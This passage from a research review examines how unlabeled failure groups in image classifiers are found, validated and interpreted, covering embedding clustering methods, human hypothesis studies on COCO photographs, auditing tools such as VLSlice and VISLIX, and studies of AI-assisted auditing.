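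Some details do disappear from embeddings of whole images. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) blurred an 8-by-8-pixel square in 1,024-by-1,024-pixel X-rays. Simple classifiers using embeddings from five models couldn't tell the altered X-rays from clean ones, with AUROCs of 0.500 to 0.503. In a test with six kinds of small alteration, using only the parts of the representation that covered the altered spot raised the AUROC to about 1.0. The models had encoded the details but lost them when condensing the image into one embedding. When the square was 64 by 64 pixels, classifiers using embeddings from two models reached AUROCs of about 0.7 or more for one kind of blur.

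Scanner noise affects the whole image, and embeddings seem to retain such image-wide information. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 networks on images of blood cells and found that their embeddings distinguished the scanners at least as well as the cell types. Much of the difference between scanners looked like a constant shift for each one, which clustering could well pick up. For chest X-rays, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* that agreement between embeddings depended more on the source dataset and the view than on the medical findings.

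The claim of suppression is therefore convincing for small local details but doubtful for the properties that a frequency profile measures. However, these studies mostly used general-purpose networks, and a classifier trained for one disease may retain less information. Clustering the same X-rays both ways, with the same number of clusters, would settle the question.

### What different embeddings treat as similar

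Whether an embedding separates two images depends on how its network was trained. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the multimodal framework's) compared CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, with DINO, which learns from images alone. Both networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same ten million images. The study then looked for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.8 in one network's embedding and below 0.5 in the other's.

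CLIP matched pictures that showed the same kind of object or the same written text, even when their styles differed. DINO matched pictures with similar colors and styles. On images of single letters and digits, the average similarity was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, so CLIP kept different symbols further apart. On simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO kept the images only slightly further apart, with an average similarity of 0.478 compared with 0.497 for CLIP. The evidence that DINO is better with low-level features is weak, and it comes from ordinary images rather than medical ones.

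*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) reports that features from RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray network trained without radiology reports, correlated better with patients' records than features from CLIP-style models did. RAD-DINO's developers ran the comparison.

The choice of embedding matters even among networks that learned without text. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbors of each of 2,500 chest X-rays in the embeddings of 18 public models. On average, two models shared 9.1% of these neighbors. Two models that the team trained on the same diagnostic labels, changing only the random seed, shared as little as 6.2%.

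The models may still contain similar information, since a classifier built on one model worked on another with almost no loss after a simple linear mapping between their embeddings. But because the neighbors differ, the same failures could form a visible group in one embedding and scatter in another, which is a further reason to cluster with more than one. A frequency profile is another option.

People may not recognize the groups either. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues asked two radiologists which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and no model matched their choices significantly more often than chance.

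### Using a group without naming it

A team can confirm a failure group on fresh data before anyone knows what its members share. Suppose a classifier errs on 20% of X-rays overall and on 30 of the 60 in one cluster. As with the soil pair in the ant example, part of that 50% may be an artifact of the clustering. To check, the team can keep the cluster's boundaries fixed and test the classifier on 100 new X-rays that fall inside them. If the classifier does no worse on this group than overall, it should make about 20 errors, give or take four. Forty errors would therefore confirm the failure, while 23 could easily be chance.

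Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, fitted Domino's clusters on one set of images and applied them to another. They also removed the true labels from the method, so it can assign a new patient's image to a group before anyone knows the diagnosis. In a test with two artificial marks on the X-rays, the method found the large performance gap caused by a hospital tag that the researchers had hidden from it. Dividing the X-rays by the other mark, which they treated as known, missed that gap.

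On real chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. None of 20 recorded attributes revealed a group this weak, and the groups didn't match patients' sex, age or ethnicity.

A group can have low accuracy without being coherent. In one group of 738 skin lesions, the classifier was right about 5%. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all its errors must be false alarms. The clustering gave heavy weight to the classifier's predictions, so it would tend to group false alarms together whatever their causes.

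The same assignment step can serve as a *membership detector*, which flags new cases that belong to the group so that a person can check them without knowing what the group has in common. In an invented example, the group makes up 5% of 1,000 X-rays, and the classifier misclassifies 40% of the group and 10% of the rest, making 115 errors in all. A detector flags 40 of the group's 50 X-rays and 40 others. A radiologist who reads those 80 images correctly will fix about 20 errors, compared with about nine for 80 images chosen at random.

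A hospital could also use a different decision threshold for each group. In 70% of their runs, Sohoni and colleagues found a cluster of benign skin lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUROC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 for lesions that needed a biopsy. The researchers warn that a single threshold based on the overall result would miss more cancers among these lesions than the hospital intended.

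### Retraining on unnamed groups

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, uses the clusters to retrain the classifier. It first trains an ordinary classifier and clusters the representations within each class. It then trains a new classifier $f$ to make the average loss in the worst cluster as small as possible:

$$\min_f \max_c \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x \text{ in cluster } c\bigr].$$

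On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst known group rose from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.7%. Clustering embeddings from BiT, the image network trained without captions, raised the CelebA figure to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% achieved with the true group labels.

The clusters helped even though they were impure. One contained at least 91% of the waterbirds photographed on land, but these birds could make up as little as 19% of its members, so someone looking through it might never guess what was wrong. Later methods recover cleaner groups. On Waterbirds, *CB-SLICE*'s precision-at-10 was up to about 65 percentage points higher than GEORGE's.

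GEORGE didn't help on skin lesions, but neither did retraining with the true group labels, so better clusters probably wouldn't have changed the result. Retraining can also fail because the groups are wrong. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment where this happened because the groups mixed images that had the misleading clue with images that didn't.

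### What is lost without a name

If a failure group has a name, such as "patients with heart-monitor cables", a team can ask other hospitals for more such X-rays. If the group is only known as "cluster 7", the team could send out the membership detector instead, but every hospital would then have to run the same embedding model on its archive. A frequency profile is easier to share because anyone can compute it from the image. Some methods add training data without naming the groups. For example, *AIA²* (2026) clusters texts by their embeddings and the model's predictions to guide data augmentation, which creates extra training examples.

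The cause of a failure is also harder to find when the group has no name. Olesen and colleagues could make drains equally common in men and women because they knew to label drains. A team could balance membership in an unnamed group the same way, but it still wouldn't know whether to change the scanner settings, correct the labels or collect images from different patients.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize unnamed failure groups because doctors can't watch for a problem that nobody can describe to them. They propose CAPRA, which estimates named properties such as age, sex and image quality from the image itself. On photographs of the retina, its groups matched the most important recorded property in 83.3% of cases, compared with about 37% for two methods that don't name their groups. But CAPRA learned to estimate those properties from labeled examples, so this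 test favors it. It can also describe a failure only in terms that someone chose in advance.

Looking at the images is still the obvious way to name a failure group, and it worked for drains and cables. But Olesen and colleagues warn that other features that cause failures may be invisible to the human eye.

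## What people conclude from unlabeled failure groups

Researchers correctly spotted the chest drains and the heart monitor cables by looking at images, but people looking at a failure group can also choose a pattern that has little to do with the failure. In a controlled test of how often this happens, about half of the hypotheses people wrote were true.

### Testing 180 hypotheses

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues used a model that detects objects in photographs from the COCO collection. They planted no failures. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four groups from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, two methods that cluster images using the model's errors. For comparison, they made four more groups per object by randomly sampling photographs in which the model had missed that object. This gave them 60 groups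 of 20 photographs each.

Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience reviewed the groups. Each student first saw 40 random photographs of an object, then the groups for that object, with the model's misses outlined in red. The students didn't know which method had produced each group. For each group, they wrote a hypothesis about where the model underperforms, marked the photographs that fit it and rated how hard it was to write. Each student reviewed 12 groups, making 180 hypotheses in all, and three students saw each group.

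To test a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers had CLIP rank the giraffe photographs by how close they were to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. They then compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of a giraffe". A hypothesis counted as true if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the photographs that fit it. The ant-and-flower hypothesis, with a gap of 9.1 points, would fail this demanding standard.

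The researchers considered 15 fitting photographs enough to test a hypothesis, and they found at least that many for 136 hypotheses. Of these hypotheses, 70 (51%) were true.

| Source of the group | Photographs that fit the hypothesis, out of 20 | True hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random misses | 8.8 | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant. Students found the groups from both clustering methods easier to describe than the random ones, but PlaneSpot's groups did not clearly lead to more true hypotheses. The four researchers who ran the study had also developed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favor Domino.

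The 35% for random misses is higher than one might expect. People who scroll through a model's errors without clustering still form some true hypotheses, so Domino's benefit is the improvement from 35% to 73%.

### How the check affects the score

The students saw unlabeled groups, but validating their hypotheses still depended on language. A hypothesis could pass only if CLIP found enough photographs that matched its wording, and it found too few for 44 of the 180. Some of those 44 may describe a rare but real failure, or a property that CLIP handles badly, such as a spatial relation. The share of true hypotheses would be 39% if all 44 were false and 63% if all were true.

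CLIP also tends to pick clear, typical views, which are easy for the model. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared one CLIP sample with another. When they compared the photographs that fit a hypothesis with the whole class, only 37% of the hypotheses were true.

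They also ranked each photograph by how much better it matched the hypothesis than it matched the object's plain name. This found enough photographs for 160 hypotheses, and 68% of those were true, probably because the search now favored unusual and therefore harder views. Domino came first and the random misses last under all three checks, so this order is much better established than the figure of 51%.

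Even with the right photographs, someone has to decide what a description covers. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers required a person in the picture and food in that person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They based such rules on the photographs the student had marked. A phrase like "far away from the camera" has no obvious cutoff.

### Descriptions that fit every picture and are still wrong

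In this study, descriptions that fit nearly the whole group did not merit the extra trust people naturally give them. Among the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation between the number of fitting photographs and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Of the hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were true, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses about these groups. These results, from only about 85 hypotheses, rule out a strong correlation but not a modest one of up to about 0.3.

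Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. In an invented example, a model misses the giraffe in 200 of 1,000 giraffe photographs. People appear in 300 of the photographs, including 60 of the misses, so the error rate is 20% with or without people. A clustering method that gives errors a lot of weight could still return 20 photographs of giraffes with people, 18 of them misses. The description "giraffes with people" would fit all 20 but wrongly suggest that the model fails more often when people are present, because the viewer sees only two of the 240 photographs with people in which the model found the giraffe.

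For any property $A$,

$$\frac{P(\text{error} \mid A)}{P(\text{error})} = \frac{P(A \mid \text{error})}{P(A)}.$$

In the example, people appear in 30% of the misses and 30% of all the photographs, so the ratio is 1 and people make no difference to the miss rate. Neither percentage can be calculated from the group of 20, where every photograph shows people because the method grouped similar photographs.

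Chen and colleagues cite this study among those showing that clustering methods often fail to produce coherent groups. The results partly support this, since 30% of the hypotheses about Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups fit fewer than ten photographs. But more coherent groups wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfectly coherent group can leave out the model's successes.

One remedy is to cluster correctly and wrongly classified images together, without favoring errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that does this after subtracting the average embedding of each class, so that the clusters depend less on the main object and more on its surroundings. The giraffes with people would then appear with their true error rate of 20%. But a failure with few examples may disappear into a larger cluster, as the misclassified ants on soil did when the software grouped them by position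 alone.

### When viewers disagree

All three students gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one of these groups, all three wrote that the model does worse on broccoli on pizza. Two of the three agreed on 45% of the groups, and all three differed on the remaining 30%.

The real agreement may be even lower, because two hypotheses counted as matching if either of two annotators thought they meant the same thing. At least one annotator accepted 48 of the 120 pairs, but both accepted only 26. If both had to accept a pair, at most eight groups (20%) could have had three matching hypotheses.

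Students can disagree about a group without any of them being wrong, because a group can contain two failures. In a pilot study, people often wrote descriptions such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study allowed only one description per group, so some students may have disagreed because they each described a different failure.

People who test software interfaces have long known about this problem. *Role of context in usability evaluations* (2012) reviews research in which evaluators examined the same system with the same method and reported substantially different problems. Testers usually respond by pooling the findings of several evaluators. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) cites research suggesting that three to five evaluators are enough to find most problems in a small system.

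Pooling makes sense for failure groups too, provided that someone tests every hypothesis. Of the students' 120 hypotheses about the 40 groups, 82 were different, so three viewers produced about two distinct ideas per group. Johnson and colleagues don't report how often at least one of a group's three hypotheses was true, which a team would need to know to decide whether the extra viewers are worth paying for.

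Discussion among viewers raises agreement but doesn't necessarily make them right. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators sorted language-model failures by what an attribution method revealed about them. They initially agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the dataset, and on 88% after discussing the definitions. Part of the gain must come from using the categories the same way, which is useful for counting failures. When people are still looking for hypotheses, it seems better for them to write down their ideas separately before talking, so that an early guess doesn't keep them from considering others.

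### What inspection costs

The students took 30 to 55 minutes for 12 groups, or 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per group. Checking takes longer, because the researchers looked at up to 80 photographs per hypothesis, which would take almost seven minutes at an assumed five seconds each. They also had to write the rules for what fits.

At those rates, one person could describe and check Domino's 20 groups in three to four hours. About 72% of the hypotheses had enough photographs for a test, and 73% of those tested were true, so the person would confirm about ten, or roughly one every 20 minutes, though some of the ten may describe the same failure. Spending the same time on random misses would confirm about six.

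With three viewers, each group takes 21 to 28 minutes instead of about ten, because there are also twice as many hypotheses to check. These figures are all for photographs of everyday objects. A radiologist would probably need more than five seconds per X-ray, and costs more per hour than a student.

### Letting people look beyond the group

Several students wanted to see more than the 20 photographs. One asked to retrieve other images to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should retrieve counterexamples, because most tools look for images similar to those that support the hypothesis.

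Psychologists have studied this habit since Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, which *Failing to Falsify* (2026) summarizes. Wason had 29 people work out a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers, and measured how often they tested sets that contradicted their current guess. Later researchers pointed out that testing examples that fit a guess isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Which test is more useful depends on how the guess is wrong. Someone who thinks a model fails on "men in suits", when it actually fails on all formal clothing, can only discover the mistake by looking at pictures that don't fit the description. But if they think it fails on "giraffes with people" and it does fine on most of those, they can discover the mistake by looking at the model's successes on pictures that do fit.

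Slyman, Kahng and Lee built counterexamples into *VLSlice*, a tool for finding biases in CLIP. The user enters two captions, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO". Each picture's score is its percentile rank for the second caption minus its rank for the first, so a picture at the 85th percentile for "CEO" and the 60th for "person" scores 0.25. The software clusters the pictures, mostly by appearance and slightly by score. Once the user has started a group, the software can suggest similar clusters, or "counterfactual" clusters that look similar but have an average score of the opposite sign.

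In a study with 22 people, some used VLSlice and the others used a plain list sorted by score. VLSlice users collected about 85 more pictures per task, though the number of groups didn't differ significantly. Their groups were also more coherent. To measure coherence, annotators looked for up to two pictures from outside a group that the researchers had mixed in with eight from it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, annotators scored 0.59 on VLSlice groups and 0.42 on list groups for the CEO task, and 0.46 and 0.20 for a similar task about nice houses.

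Many people who used the plain list named a group "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. A VLSlice user started with a similar group, looked at the counterfactual clusters, and realized that the group showed "men in suits". He then searched separately for women's formal clothing. People who used the list were almost as confident as VLSlice users (5.5 versus 5.7 out of 7), although their groups were less coherent.

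This supports showing counterexamples, but the study can't isolate their effect because the plain list also lacked clusters, search and a plot of the results. Unlike Johnson and colleagues, Slyman and colleagues didn't test the finished hypotheses on new pictures.

### Experts with a map of the errors

Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built *VISLIX*, a tool for models that locate objects in photographs. It embeds false alarms and missed objects together with their surroundings, clusters the embeddings and draws them on a map. Language models then write an explanation for each cluster. Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance and automated driving each explored the tool for 30 minutes.

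One of them noticed a dense patch on the map that the clustering algorithm hadn't marked as a group. He selected it, saw many pictures of people with horses, and saved it as a new group. Only 32% of the model's detections of people in that group were correct. This is an example of what Plumb and colleagues had suggested, that people might see groups on a map that an algorithm misses or merges.

Another expert suspected that snow made the model worse at finding cars, and VISLIX is meant to let people test such ideas. He searched for "Car in the snow weather" and selected five false alarms and eight missed cars. VISLIX reported that 38% of the detections in this group were correct and that the model had found 27% of the cars, which implies only three correct detections. The search covers the model's errors, and VISLIX then adds correct detections that lie close to them in the embedding. Snowy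 pictures in which the model did well could easily lie further away, so the group doesn't show whether snow matters. The giraffe example has the same selection problem.

The search also depends on text, because it compares the query with the machine-written explanations. It could find snow because VISLIX prompts a vision-language model with a question about the weather in every picture, and someone had to think of including that question.

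Two of the experts found the explanations superficial, and some of the explanations were wrong. For one group of dog pictures, the explanation was that the model had mistaken towels and pillows for dogs. More likely, the towels and pillows hid part of the dog.

The experts' groups still proved useful. Yan and colleagues trained the person-detection model for one more round on pictures resembling eight of the saved groups. Its overall detection score rose from 75.4% to 78.8% when they chose the pictures by embedding, and to 78.5% when they used the groups' descriptions. An extra round on the ordinary training data instead lowered the score to 72.7%. The descriptions worked almost as well as the embeddings here, even though some of VISLIX's explanations were poor.

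### When a language model helps the auditor

If a language model suggests the names, people may simply accept them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, once alone and once with three AI assistants. One assistant suggested prompts, one flagged possible failures in the conversation, and one drafted the report. The students were inventing tests rather than looking at failure groups, but they also had to decide whether to trust a machine's description of a failure.

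With help, the average success rate of a student's attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Students also tried more kinds of attack, averaging 3.3 each instead of 2.5. But the number of failure types per student hardly changed, and the students as a group reached no new categories of failure or attack.

That last result is less informative than it seems, because the researchers sorted everything into eight failure types and a fixed list of attack strategies, all of which the unaided students had already covered. A new kind of failure would have had no category of its own. The assistance could still matter for a smaller team. Without it, only two of the 71 students tried to extract private information, so a random team of ten would have had a 26% chance of including at least one of them. With it, at least four students tried each strategy, which raises that chance to at least 46%.

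The students rarely questioned the assistants' judgments. The second assistant flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students' reports gave the same category in 96% of those. Yet only 51 of the 310 attempts succeeded by the researchers' measure, and some students complained that the assistant flagged harmless replies. The students also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One admitted not spending "much time actually thinking about it".

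Suggestions can also steer people before they have formed a view. Six students said they were drawn toward the style of the suggested prompts. In *DECODE* (2026), experts interpreted features of a language model from examples of text that activates them. One expert read the machine's suggested names first, searched the examples for the suggested idea of "missing", and found few matches. Another looked at the examples first, but borrowed a machine-written name when the examples were ambiguous. Both eventually noticed that the names fit badly, so careful people can recover from a poor suggestion. An auditor who wants a check on language-first auditing should still let people see the pictures before any machine-written names.

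### People think in words too

A more basic objection is that people may need words to see what a group of failures has in common, even without a machine's suggestions. If they notice mainly what they can name, they will miss some of the same failures that a language model misses.

Psychologists have good evidence for part of this. Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Finding categories through words*, tested whether a name for a feature helps people learn a category as well as talk about it. An earlier version, *Using Language to Discover Categories*, describes one experiment with colors and one with shapes. People learned faster and more accurately when the features were easy to name, even though the categories had the same structure. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) compared easy-to-name colors such as red with hard-to-name colors such as mauve. The advantage of easy names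 was 1.06 standard deviations for 90 adults and 0.57 for 97 children aged four to six.

These people were learning categories with feedback, which is easier than discovering what a failure group has in common, so hard-to-name features could cause more difficulty in an audit. However, these features slowed learning but did not prevent it, so human inspection should still catch some failures that never appear in a caption.

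In the VLSlice study, the tool people used may have influenced which groups they found. On the house task, 45% of the ideas from people using the plain list concerned simple visual properties, such as blurry or black-and-white pictures. Among VLSlice users it was 14%, and they more often found groups related to wealth, culture or housing density. That is an improvement for an audit of social bias, but a tool that draws people toward familiar social categories could make the results worse for an audit of X-rays, where noise and sharpness may matter most.

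Domain experts may do better because they have more words for what they see. In the study with children, those who knew more of the difficult color words were better at learning the categories that used difficult colors. A radiologist can name things that an engineer sees only as gray smudges, and it was a radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains. Johnson and colleagues likewise think clinicians might interpret groups differently from the students in their study.

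But expertise can also narrow attention. *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning* reviews research on teaching people to recognize types of rock, which vary continuously in many ways. Descriptions written by geology educators can direct learners to the features that matter, or bias them toward a few features so that they neglect the rest. The evidence on whether these descriptions help is mixed. None of these studies had experts and non-experts write hypotheses about the same failure groups and then tested which hypotheses were true.

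### Recognizing a group before naming it

People can also show that they see what a group has in common without saying what it is. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) showed people some pictures from a machine-made group, then two new ones, and asked which of the two belonged. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. To measure how well words capture the group, they repeated the test with a short description in place of the example pictures.

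People usually chose correctly more than 90% of the time when the wrong answer was a random picture, even for many groups that matched ImageNet's existing labels poorly. Accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% when the wrong answer came from the most similar other group. People could tell roughly what kind of picture belonged in a group, but often not how the group differed from the most similar one.

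An audit needs the harder version, because a failure group's closest neighbors may be pictures the model handles well. Huang and colleagues asked people to pick the odd failure out of five. The odd one came from a different cluster of failures, so their 93% result doesn't show that people could tell failures from successes.

An auditor could adapt the test by showing viewers ten members of a failure group, followed by a pair of pictures: a new failure from the same region of the embedding and a similar picture that the model got right. If viewers pick the failure in 28 of 40 pairs, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, they can probably see something worth naming. Unlike the students' descriptions, this test includes the model's successes from the start.

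Leaving failure groups unlabeled doesn't remove language completely. Viewers may silently name the pictures, and *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* discusses the criticism that people judge things as similar partly because they share a name. But viewers can answer without first finding the right word. If they do no better than guessing, the team can still confirm the failure on fresh data and use the group without a name, as researchers have done with X-rays, instead of accepting whichever description someone suggests.
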